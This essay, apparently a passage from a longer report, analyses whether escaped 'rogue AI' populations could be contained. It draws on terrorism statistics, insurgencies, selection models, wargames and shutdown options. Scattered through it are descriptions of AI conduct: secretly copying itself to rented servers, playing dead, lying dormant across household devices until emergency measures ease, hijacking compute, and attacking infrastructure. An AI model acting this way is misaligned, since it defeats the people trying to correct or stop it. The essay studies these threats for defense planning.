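In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used data on 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 to estimate how likely an attack the size of September 11 had been. They removed September 11 from the data and fitted curves to the remaining large attacks. In a simple version of their calculation, which uses a power law with an exponent of about 2.4, an attack that killed at least 10 people had about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing 2,749 or more, the figure they used for New York. There were 994 attacks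 that killed at least 10, so the chance of at least one on the scale of September 11 in the 40 years was about 32 percent.

Clauset and Woodard's fuller estimates of the chance of an attack as deadly as September 11 ranged from 11 to 35 percent, depending on the shape of the curve. All the curves fitted the known attacks about equally well and differed mainly where there were almost no data. In one version, the 90 percent confidence interval ran from 18 to 67 percent. Clauset and Woodard concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier, although it was nearly six times as deadly as the next-largest attack in their data. When they separated attacks by weapon, the chance of one that large was 37 percent for explosives and only 2 percent for chemical or biological weapons, because chemical and biological attacks were so rare.

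"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack as deadly as those of September 11, 2001, between 2012 and 2021, if the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year. By most counts no single attack in that period killed as many people, though Islamic State murdered perhaps 1,700 captured recruits near the Iraqi city of Tikrit in June 2014. One decade without such an attack is consistent with the forecast but does little to test it.

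These formulas have serious limits. The calculation treats all the world's terrorism as one steady process, and Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to believe this in a strong sense. A pattern across hundreds of groups also may not apply to any one of them. For example, a gang with rifles cannot kill 100,000 people in an afternoon, even if the curve implies that it could. Other researchers told Gilbert that nine wars were too few to establish a universal law. They also doubted the Johnson team's explanation, which assumes that insurgent cells merge and split freely while the total number of insurgents stays roughly constant.

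Forecasts based only on past events can also underestimate future risk. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of someone in 1864 forecasting from history alone how many US presidents would be assassinated in the next 40 years. No president had been assassinated by then, so the forecast would have been zero, but three were assassinated during those 40 years.

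No one can fit such a curve for rogue AI, because there is no list of its attacks. Malware is weak evidence that the tail could be heavy there too. Most malicious programs do modest damage, but NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in losses in 2017. An AI population might also be more prone to extremes than a human movement. Human cells seldom all attack on the same day, but identical AI copies could do so without planning it if they reacted the same way to the same news. The steady pattern in the human data comes from many groups acting more or less independently, which AI copies might not do.

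### Groups that outlasted their restraints

Some contained groups eventually do much more harm than one huge attack would. After American and Afghan forces overthrew the Taliban in late 2001, its leaders regrouped in Pakistan and fought a long insurgency. They took over much of the countryside, but for most of twenty years they could not hold a major city, so by that measure the policy of containing them was working. In 2015 they captured Kunduz but lost it again in about two weeks.

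The Afghan government's defense against the Taliban worked largely because of American aircraft, money and mechanics. In February 2020 the United States agreed to leave, and the Taliban promised in return not to let al-Qaeda use Afghanistan to threaten America. On paper the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police, but many units lost their air support and supplies, and their commanders made deals to surrender. The first provincial capital fell on August 6, 2021, and Kabul fell nine days later. In July 2022 an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in the center of Kabul.

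Syria followed a similar course. A ceasefire in March 2020 left the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham confined to the northwest, where it governed, trained and waited. Meanwhile, the government's protectors grew weaker as Russia fought in Ukraine and Israel battered Hezbollah. The group attacked in November 2024 and took Damascus in eleven days.

In both countries the insurgents had been too weak to win while outsiders supported the government. Their opponents then became weaker, so the insurgents did not need to become much stronger to win. Outsiders can also misread a group's silence. Many Israeli officials believed they had deterred Hamas, until its fighters and their allies killed about 1,200 people on October 7, 2023.

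If a rogue AI population did little damage for years, it would be hard to tell why from the outside. It might be unable to do more, dependent on the people around it, afraid of provoking a hunt, or content with what it had. It might also be waiting for the companies and governments containing it to cut their budgets or turn on each other.

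## Whether containment would last as AI improves

Containment of the Taliban and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham failed mainly because the protectors of the governments they fought grew weaker. The insurgents had learned much over the years, but people learn only as fast as they can train recruits and pass on experience. A contained AI population could break out even if its opponents stayed as strong as ever, because its abilities might improve within months. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly notes that natural selection and the spread of culture limit how fast living things adapt, while an AI agent can change its behavior quickly by learning from new information or using rewritten prompts, the text instructions that steer it.

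A surviving AI could do its own research and retrain itself, or get a newer model that someone else had built. It could also stay hidden until chips became cheaper or defenders lost interest.

### Falling behind on little compute

Ngo doubted that rogue AIs could keep up with AI companies with far less compute, and the difference in resources is large. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up 77 percent. At roughly $30,000 each, the 160,000 chips in a thousand of Wijk's cells would cost about $4.8 billion, less than 1 percent of that amount.

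Whether that share stays small depends on relative growth. If rogue compute doubles every a years and legitimate compute every b years, the ratio between them after t years is

ratio(t) = ratio(0) × 2^(t/a − t/b)

Suppose the ratio of rogue to legitimate compute starts at 1 percent and legitimate compute doubles every year. If rogue compute also doubles every year, the ratio stays at 1 percent. If it takes two years to double, the ratio falls to 0.25 percent after four years. If it doubles every six months, rogue AIs catch up in under seven years.

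A young rogue population might double much faster than that, but in the growth model it would hit its ceiling long before it matched the companies. It could avoid this only by taking compute from other people on a huge scale. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought a rogue AI that was good at hacking might do this and end up with more than 90 percent of the internet. That would take far more skill than renting a server, and the companies would have AIs that were at least as skilled and were looking for the same weaknesses.

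Competition could also reduce a rogue AI's income. Another participant expected companies to run agents that rent their own servers and reinvest their profits, until the price of AI work fell to the cost of the compute. If a GPU costs a dollar an hour and the newest models earn just enough to cover that, an older rogue model that does half as much work earns 50 cents an hour and loses 50 cents. A rogue AI that fell behind could then run out of money for compute. But this applies only to honest work on rented machines. If the AI steals, its income depends on how well its victims protect themselves, and if it hijacks computers, it pays almost nothing for them.

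A rogue AI might also avoid improving itself. According to *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an early AI with goals of its own would have to solve the alignment problem in secret before building a successor, or the successor might not share its goals. If it could not, it might flee and protect its own existence instead. An AI that reasoned this way could survive for a long time without getting stronger, which is what optimists about containment hope for. But every copy would have to be equally cautious, because one that cared less about its successor's goals would upgrade first and might soon outnumber the others.

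### Better AI for the defenders

Defenders would have improving AI too, and more of it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet expect a government that uses AI well to have much better weapons and defenses and to make decisions in real time. All three work or have worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

They are less confident about the government they have now. They argue that military planning over decades no longer matches the speed of technical progress. The US Navy, for example, began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. They also point out that AI is trained on public descriptions of how defenders detect malicious behavior, which they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans. Once a rogue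 AI could replicate and secure its own compute or energy, they write, sanctions, legal liability and even force might stop working. Their paper is an argument about planning and does not test AI defenders against AI attackers, so it cannot show who would win.

Rogue AIs that lag too far behind the companies' best models to threaten computer networks could still endanger public health. A rogue population that stayed a year behind would have, in late 2027, roughly the abilities of the best models of late 2026. By then, defenders might have fixed most of the software flaws those models could find, but they would be much less likely to have prepared for every pathogen those models could help someone make.

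The defenders' growing lead might provoke a rogue AI to attack early. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests that AI systems that know a newer model will soon replace them may take large risks. A rogue AI that saw itself falling behind would be in much the same position, since its chances would be better now than later. The argument that time favors the defenders is therefore most reassuring about AIs that are too weak to attack yet, or that don't plan ahead.

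### Selection among the survivors

Segerie expected selection among the surviving copies to favor those that protected themselves, for instance by playing dead, and eventually to push them toward a full takeover. He thought selection would act on goals as well as abilities, so the survivors would increasingly want to survive. He put the probability of a gradual loss of control at 60 percent once AIs could fully adapt, but this is a personal judgment, not based on data or a model. Ngo called the general argument that natural selection favors AIs over humans "fairly weak".

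Selection among copies of a rogue AI requires differences that the copies pass on. Computers can copy a file of weights exactly, so selection would have very little effect on 10,000 identical copies. The differences would have to come from retraining, other models, or the notes and prompts that copies give one another. For example, if one copy recorded which hosting companies closed its accounts and passed that record on, its descendants would last longer than the other copies, even with the same weights.

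Selection can also be slow. If one copy in 1,000 has a trait that makes its line grow 10 percent a week faster than the others, the trait would take about 17 months to reach half the population. Starting from one copy in a million, it would take nearly three years. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about blind selection. It finds that adaptation speeds up when AIs can inherit what earlier ones learned, and speeds up further when they create and choose their own improved variants. It suggests that developers may need to limit or suspend self-improvement, but this is possible only for AIs that somebody still controls.

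*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how selection would act on AIs that either help humans or put all their resources into copying themselves. In the model, helping slows reproduction, so selection removes it unless humans give something back. Humans can do this by restoring the AIs that helped them after a shared failure, such as a fault that disables many copies at once, which makes helping a form of insurance against such failures.

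Helping humans works as insurance for AIs only if humans usually restore the AIs that helped. Suppose a shared failure occurs in 2 percent of AI generations and helping reduces an AI's normal reproduction by 10 percent. By the model's formulas, humans would need to be about 86 percent accurate in choosing which AIs to restore for any helpful behavior to survive, even if the AIs had no way to restore themselves. AIs that can restart without humans have less reason to help as insurance, and above some level of independence they have no such reason.

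A rogue population would be close to the worst case in this model because it could restart itself and hardly anyone would restore it on purpose. Lo and Zhao also found that strong penalties can favor AIs that merely look helpful or that evade control, because humans judge behavior imperfectly. Good behavior established under control can fade once the restrictions end.

Luck mattered a great deal in the simulations. With the same starting conditions, humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs. In one run, the AIs suffered five shared failures during the first human generation, and humans went on to flourish. In another, the AIs suffered only one, and the human population fell toward zero. The model assumes that self-directed AIs harm humans, so these results are not evidence that they would. But they illustrate how early setbacks to a growing AI population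 could give humans time that decides the outcome.

A campaign to remove rogue AI would likely select for evasion, since the copies that are hardest to find would survive. It is less clear that it would select for seeking power. While defenders were hunting hard, a small, quiet copy might outlast an ambitious one that attracted attention, which would help limit the harm. But staying quiet would be less of an advantage once the hunt eased, and faster-growing copies could then outnumber the quiet ones.

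### Petty survival and better software

A rogue AI could improve without doing research or evolving if it could install something better that others had made. *Outlaw Code* describes how this might happen. Its title refers to software that no human can turn off, such as a botnet whose controller is in jail. In one of its milder scenarios, somebody carelessly uses an AI to set up a server, and the software secretly rents a second server and runs a copy of itself there. The person notices that the price is twice what he expected but pays it. The copy does little harm and lasts until someone discovers it or he stops renting the server.

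A longer scenario takes place over decades. Every couple of years, an advanced AI at a research company secretly sets up servers running rogue AIs. These are too clumsy to succeed at crime or business, but some stay online for years. Then more capable software becomes efficient enough to run on their servers. Some of the rogue AIs install it, become effective thieves and money launderers, and use the proceeds to buy more compute. Eventually they set up front companies, make political donations, and buy land and robots. They never get good at making themselves more intelligent, and are dangerous in roughly the way human criminals are.

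*Outlaw Code* is speculation, but neglected machines do get put to new uses. Some of the addresses infected with Conficker later turned up in the GameoverZeus botnet, although human criminals supplied the new software in that case. Better software would also let each copy earn more, and in the growth model a modest rise in the growth rate can multiply the size at which a population levels off. Years of petty crime would therefore be poor evidence that the same servers wouldn't later be used for something more serious.

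The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, describes a faster version of this. It imagines about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, most trying to earn money and about 3 percent pursuing destructive goals. AI companies help governments suppress the most harmful ones. The rogue AIs have too little compute to improve much by themselves, as Ngo would expect. Then a much stronger model leaks in early 2027. Within a month anyone with enough compute can run it, and it soon replaces most of the rogue AIs, whose number grows to about a million.

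The story's dates already look too early, since Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed escape as of June 2026. A new model could still plausibly replace an old one, because it could take over the old model's hidden servers, stolen accounts and human helpers. Containing weak rogue AIs would then depend partly on how well companies guarded their newest weights, and also on what they chose to publish, which no single government controls.

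### Slowing down with a rogue AI in hiding

A government that suspected a capable rogue AI was hiding would have to decide whether to let companies keep developing better models. Stopping them might allow the rogue AI to catch up, but each new model could also escape or leak. For example, if companies released 20 major models a year and each had a 2 percent chance of starting a lasting rogue population, there would be about a 33 percent chance each year that at least one did.

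Greenblatt said his main fear about rogue AIs was that they might overtake the AI companies if the world slowed development because AI had become dangerous. He guessed that fairly powerful rogue AIs would make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work. If he meant a fifth of the original probability, an even chance of success would fall to 40 percent. Like Segerie's 60 percent, his estimate is one person's judgment with no calculation behind it. Ngo thought governments could cut off most of the rogue AIs' compute during the slowdown.

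How much a pause would help a rogue AI depends on where its improvements come from.

| Source of improvement | If companies pause | If companies continue |
|---|---|---|
| The rogue AI's own research | It closes the gap | It probably falls further behind |
| Models that companies publish or fail to protect | It stops improving once it has the latest one | It follows some distance behind |
| A cooperating copy still inside a company | It loses much of its help | It improves along with the company |

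Even an AI that does its own research might gain little from a short pause in AI companies' progress. If it is 18 months behind the companies and improves a third as fast as they normally do, a two-year pause would give it eight months' worth of progress and leave it ten months behind. The pause would have to last four and a half years for it to catch up. A pause would be much riskier if the rogue AI could improve nearly as fast as the companies normally do, but an AI confined to a few hidden servers probably could not, unless research came to need far less compute.

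The third row of the table comes from a story discussed in *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, which compares four fictional escapes. In that story, the escaped copies work with a copy the company still runs, so most of the improvement happens on the company's own machines. Rogue AIs matter least in a story where the first ones are weak, people know about them, and superintelligence arrives slowly because it needs so much data and compute. The comparison leaves open whether a real escape would lead to an international pause or to a rush to build smarter AIs to hunt the rogue one.

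David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, described a role-playing exercise in a 2026 essay on whether a single rogue AI could destroy humanity. He had taken part in it in Washington about a year earlier, alongside well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. When an AI unmistakably went rogue, the players had all the servers unplugged internationally, but locking everything down took them a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and at the end the players largely agreed that they had lost.

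The exercise is weak evidence about what would really happen. The players judged that a superintelligence would probably find some way to expand, but they did not have to show how. The exercise was based on the original *AI 2027*, which the summary that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum describes as a "best guess", informed partly by earlier wargames. Another game built on the same guesses cannot confirm them. The exercise also assumed that a superintelligence could survive on a few computers, whereas Greenblatt thought that even a merely capable model might need eight to twelve large servers to run. Finally, it was only one game, and it dealt with the kind of AI that Ngo had excluded from his optimism.

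Exercises are better at exposing mistakes in a plan than at estimating the odds. The players had switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one, then took their time building safer replacements. Krueger doubts that handing the fight to friendly AIs is the answer, because people might have to keep building stronger ones and giving them more power for as long as a rogue AI might be hiding. He discusses an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that well-aligned AIs could copy any strategy that worked for a rogue one, so the side with more resources would win. If that is right, the defenders' enormous lead in compute should be decisive. But the argument assumes AIs that their owners can trust completely, and nobody yet knows how to build those.

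Gruetzemacher favors making society more resilient, for instance by securing power and food supplies, partly because this is politically easier than slowing AI down. He accepts that a rogue AI may survive for a time while contained. But he warns that if the authorities relax emergency measures while it survives, the danger may return at nearly its old level, and the AI may have learned from its failed attempt. Ending a pause in AI development could carry the same risk.

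### Trends to watch

Spending on data centers favors the defenders as long as it grows faster than the compute rogue AIs can get. The gap between private models and open ones, which anyone can download, matters nearly as much because it limits how good a rogue AI could become without stealing anything. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that open models were not far behind. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with a score of 58. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest among open models at the time. AIs that had escaped earlier would be easier to contain if the gap widened, but if it closed, they could have nearly the best AI in the world for only the cost of running it.

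AI agents are also getting better at working alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that agents could not yet work alone long enough to cause a loss of control. They often lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The report noted that the length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

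The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has grown faster recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and in May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a little over four months, using a stricter standard of success. A seven-month doubling time multiplies task length by about 3.3 in a year, and a four-month one multiplies it by 8. METR reported in May that its tasks could no longer reliably measure models that can handle tasks that take humans more than 16 hours. Defenders also benefit from more capable agents, but they can step in when an agent gets stuck. A rogue AI would often have to manage alone, so better autonomy probably helps it more.

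Cheaper hardware would help rogue AIs too. Air and colleagues expect each generation of models to come closer to self-replicating on ordinary machines, and think containment will become much harder once models can do so.

The most useful test would measure how quickly defenders using the best available AI can find and remove rogue AI copies that are trying to hide, and whether that time gets shorter with each generation of models. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

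## What a campaign against a rogue AI would take

Even defenders with better technology have to keep using it for as long as the threat lasts. Suppressing a hidden group takes money, staff and legal powers for years, and it also burdens people who have nothing to do with the group.

### What Colombia paid

The FARC had about 20,000 fighters in 2002, when Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia and promised to defeat them. He declared a state of emergency within days and taxed the wealthy to pay for more troops. By about 2012 the country had some 450,000 soldiers and police, and the FARC had fewer than 10,000 fighters. The United States gave Colombia more than $10 billion between 2000 and 2016, much of it for security and the fight against drugs.

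Colombia had at least 45 soldiers and police for each remaining FARC guerrilla, though these forces also had to deal with other armed groups and ordinary crime. Even then, the government did not destroy the FARC, and a minority of fighters rejected the 2016 peace agreement or later went back to war.

Soldiers in the campaign also killed people they were supposed to protect. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the Colombian court that tries crimes from the war, reported in 2021 that soldiers had killed at least 6,402 civilians between 2002 and 2008 and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat. Commanders had judged units by body counts and rewarded kills with money, leave and promotions. Colombians call this the "false positives" scandal.

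Uribe's emergency decrees let soldiers in two special zones search homes and make arrests without a warrant, until the Constitutional Court struck down much of the scheme. The national intelligence agency, the DAS, spied illegally on judges, journalists and opposition politicians, and the government dissolved it in 2011.

A campaign against software would avoid the worst of this, since deleting a program kills nobody. But the incentive behind the Colombian murders could reappear in a milder form. If a government judged cloud companies by how many rogue copies they removed, a company could improve its figures by closing the accounts of customers whose legitimate AI agents looked unusual.

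### Officials rehearse a robot insurgency

Colombia's government at least knew whom it was fighting, unlike the players in Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND designed and ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

In each two-hour run, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and nobody knew why.

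The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves around Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks, which the United States would have difficulty getting while mobilizing against China.

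OpenAI took about a week to conclude that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a week of uncertainty about who was behind an attack is realistic. A rogue AI might therefore do its greatest damage by provoking a war between states that blamed each other for its attacks.

Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. The players found that the government lacked the means to take most other steps. It had no good way to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down everything, and no team that could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI model, because most people with that skill work for AI companies. The players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and some asked for communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised.

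All four groups wanted a prearranged channel to China. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an AI safety channel, which might fill that gap if both sides use it. Two groups could not agree on the public's role. Some players thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

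The exercise is better evidence about gaps in planning than about what AI could do. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, and in one run nine of the 12 were junior analysts. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but in the script they were given, the AI had already spread through the world's computer systems.

### Pulses, shutdowns and hunters

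In the second turn, the players looked for ways to attack the AI itself, from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer (2025) examines the more drastic options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and can keep running without human maintenance, a far more extreme case than Wijk had in mind. He considers three measures that the United States might be able to carry out worldwide, quickly and without other countries' help.

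The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics by creating sudden high voltages in the wires attached to them. The pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. At that rate, covering all of the world's land would take about 1,500, which is most of the nuclear warheads that the United States has deployed.

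An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions could easily do more harm to people than to the AI. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Long, exposed power lines would probably be badly damaged. An unplugged drive in a cupboard would be among the likelier things to survive, because it has no long cable to pick up the pulse. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

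The second measure is to shut down the internet to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to do this.

| Method | What the United States would have to control | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the biggest networks stop announcing routes for traffic | Nearly all of those networks, many of them foreign | Set up routes through smaller networks |
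| Shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect the physical links | More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables | Use satellites and private cables |

The second method looks the most practical, although saved copies of the addresses would keep most websites reachable for about a day. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key cables might disrupt most but not all traffic. Any of these methods would also disrupt banks, emergency services and industrial controls.

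An internet shutdown would not remove the AI, and the people hunting it would have to coordinate offline. A shutdown would work especially poorly against Wijk's cells. If a cell's servers are all in one building, they can keep working together without an outside connection, and the cell would lose only its income and its contact with other cells.

Vermeer's third measure is to release specialized AI tools. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the machines the rogue AI was using and waste the computing power it needed. The other kind, "hunter/killer AI", would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Hunters could run on whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But people could lose control of the hunters, a realistic worry after the attack on Hugging Face, and the restrictions needed to prevent that might leave the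 hunters too weak to win.

Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other two measures but calls them highly speculative. He concludes that there is no reliable technical remedy for a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important. This conclusion applies only to that extreme case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and says that targeted options would probably be better when defenders know where the AI is.

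AI companies are also building their own kill switches, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of US congressman Ted Lieu, called for such a switch after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that summer. A company's switch can stop a model on computers the company controls, but it probably would not stop a copy that had already moved to someone else's server.

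### Stopping an incident and ending it

Gruetzemacher divides the response to an escaped AI into two steps. The first, which he calls containment, is only emergency action to halt an incident by cutting off what the AI depends on, which could be data centers, networks, robots, factories or electricity. The second, neutralization, is eliminating the threat before anyone turns those things back on.

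Dormant copies make the second step hard. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many household devices before the shutdown and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their emergency measures, the program reassembles the AI. This is a thought experiment, and the AI would need access to a great many devices, but the reassembly program could be quite simple. Officials could not learn much by waiting, since the network would show no rogue activity whether the AI was destroyed or dormant.

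Gruetzemacher sees no surer remedy than keeping some of the emergency measures in place indefinitely or replacing the networks and computers altogether. He doubts that any government would do either unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

He also sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data center. Class 1 measures restrict networks or computing more widely. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power and factories, and would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medicine. He suggests moving up a class once the AI has done roughly as much damage as the stronger response would.

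If most of the expected harm comes from rare but extreme outcomes, the damage so far is a poor guide to when to order a shutdown. A better test is whether the future harm a shutdown is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If a shutdown costs $500 billion and has a 20 percent chance of working, it is worthwhile only if success would prevent more than $2.5 trillion in harm. If stockpiles and backup power cut the cost to $100 billion, the break-even point falls to $500 billion. This is part of why Gruetzemacher wants societies to prepare for shutdowns. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect it to be survivable.

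People could lose control of AI without facing an opponent, for example if many AI agents interacted too fast for people to follow and caused a crash that none of them intended. For such accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic cutoffs like those that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. For an AI that resists, he proposes a series of deliberate, escalating steps, each of which officials would keep in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

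That verification is the weak point, and Gruetzemacher leaves both it and detection outside his framework. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) focuses much more on how anyone would raise the alarm. It found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It recommends a shared definition, regular drills at AI companies, and protection for employees who report problems. It also says governments should consider making companies report incidents, and warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone notices.

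The two plans fit together fairly well, but neither explains how officials could confirm that the last copy was gone. Without a way to confirm this, a government following Gruetzemacher's plan might never feel safe enough to end an emergency that was itself doing great harm.

### Eradicate, police or harden

After the emergency, a government would have to choose how to deal with the rogue AIs that remained. It could make one all-out attempt to eradicate them, police them indefinitely, or harden likely targets so that the AIs could do less damage.

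To eradicate a rogue AI population, defenders would have to find even the best-hidden copies and destroy every stored file of weights. Eradication could end the expense of the campaign, but the benefit may not last. If there were a one in three chance each year that a new rogue population started, one would appear after about three years on average. The government would also have to keep the teams that found the first escape so they could look for new ones. Eradication makes most sense soon after an escape, when there are few copies and nobody has published the weights.

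Policing requires less certainty, because hosting companies, banks and police forces remove the copies of the AI they find and accept that they will miss some. Like the policing of small terrorist groups, it relies on local knowledge, since a hosting company knows better than any ministry which of its customers look strange.

A campaign against a rogue AI is in danger of weakening. Officials may cut budgets after a few quiet years. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, finds that controls on dangerous AI capabilities can also become less effective without any change in policy. Cheaper chips and better free models would both have this effect. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the danger but may not contain it permanently.

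Defenders can harden targets without finding the AI. After September 11, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which protect a plane even from hijackers nobody has identified. Similar measures could protect a power station or a laboratory from a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded permission from a system that people control, and giving power plants shutdown controls that nobody can override remotely. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence is bound by the limits of physics and computation, so defenders could base safeguards on those limits instead of trying to outthink it.

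*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that stopping an AI at the moment it tries to do harm would work whether the AI was rogue or was obeying a criminal or a hostile government. Sytsma similarly expects that, in the long run, controlling the models will matter less than controlling the other things needed to do harm with them. For a rogue AI trying to make a pathogen, that might mean controls on the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

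Hardening can backfire. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. The captain might have saved them, but the reinforced door kept him out. A system sealed against outsiders could likewise protect an AI that was already inside it. Hardening also does little for people whom an AI cheats or persuades, because their judgment can't be secured the way a system can.

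| Strategy | When it works best | What it costs | Central surveillance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at eradication | Soon after an escape, before the weights spread | A very large sum at once, and more if it fails | A great deal, since one missed copy can restart the population |
| Continuous policing | When copies spread more slowly than defenders can remove them | A steady expense with no clear end | Some, to connect separate discoveries |
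| Hardening | When the worst harms depend on a few kinds of target | High at first, then maintenance | Little, apart from common standards |

Combining hardening with policing looks like the best long-term choice against AIs of the kind Wijk described, which can survive but not take over. Policing can limit the petty crime that hardening cannot stop, and hardening reduces the harm done by copies that the police miss. An early attempt at eradication would still be worth making if it took few resources. A government might have to attempt eradication against an AI that was rapidly getting stronger, even if the attempt were unlikely to succeed.

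### Who watches, and for how long

Much of this work does not need a central authority. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that individuals, companies, infrastructure operators, and local and state governments can all make a country more resilient to AI accidents and attacks. For example, a water company can install manual valves without knowing what its customers do online. Tracking the supply of computing power is harder to divide among many organizations, because an AI could buy a few chips from each of a hundred sellers without any of them seeing an unusual order. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track where advanced AI chips are, partly through location checks built into the chips.

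Civil libertarians have good reason to worry about such powers. Governments have often used wartime surveillance against their critics, as the DAS did in Colombia. Mass surveillance may also be ineffective. After September 11 the United States secretly collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, but in 2014 an official oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

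Searching everyone's computers for rogue AI would also put many innocent people under suspicion. Suppose 10,000 out of 100 million home computers host a rogue copy, and a scan detects 90 percent of the copies but wrongly flags one clean computer in 1,000. It would find 9,000 copies and flag about 100,000 clean computers, so about 11 of every 12 flagged computers would have no rogue copy on them.

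In two of RAND's exercises, participants worried that building shutdown switches into large numbers of products could harm security and civil rights. A government could use the switches to disable a protester's car, for example, and so could a hacker who stole the codes.

Defenders of surveillance can reply that the most capable models need large, expensive clusters of chips. Inspectors could check who owns a cluster and how much electricity it uses without reading anyone's messages, much as banks check their customers' identities. Defenders can also argue that a government caught unprepared by a disaster would probably demand much harsher powers than it would have needed beforehand.

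The reply is convincing for data centers but not for small models on household devices, where finding the AI would mean searching private property on a huge scale. On those devices, it is probably better to limit what the copies can do. Manufacturers could ship more secure devices, and owners could choose to run a scanner that reports only to them.

Legislators could also make any emergency powers expire unless they vote to renew them. Britain tried this with the Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974, but Parliament kept versions of it in force for more than 25 years. Renewal would be more tempting with a rogue AI, because no official could promise that the last copy was gone. An expiry date would protect people's liberties only if legislators were willing to let the powers lapse while the AI might still exist.
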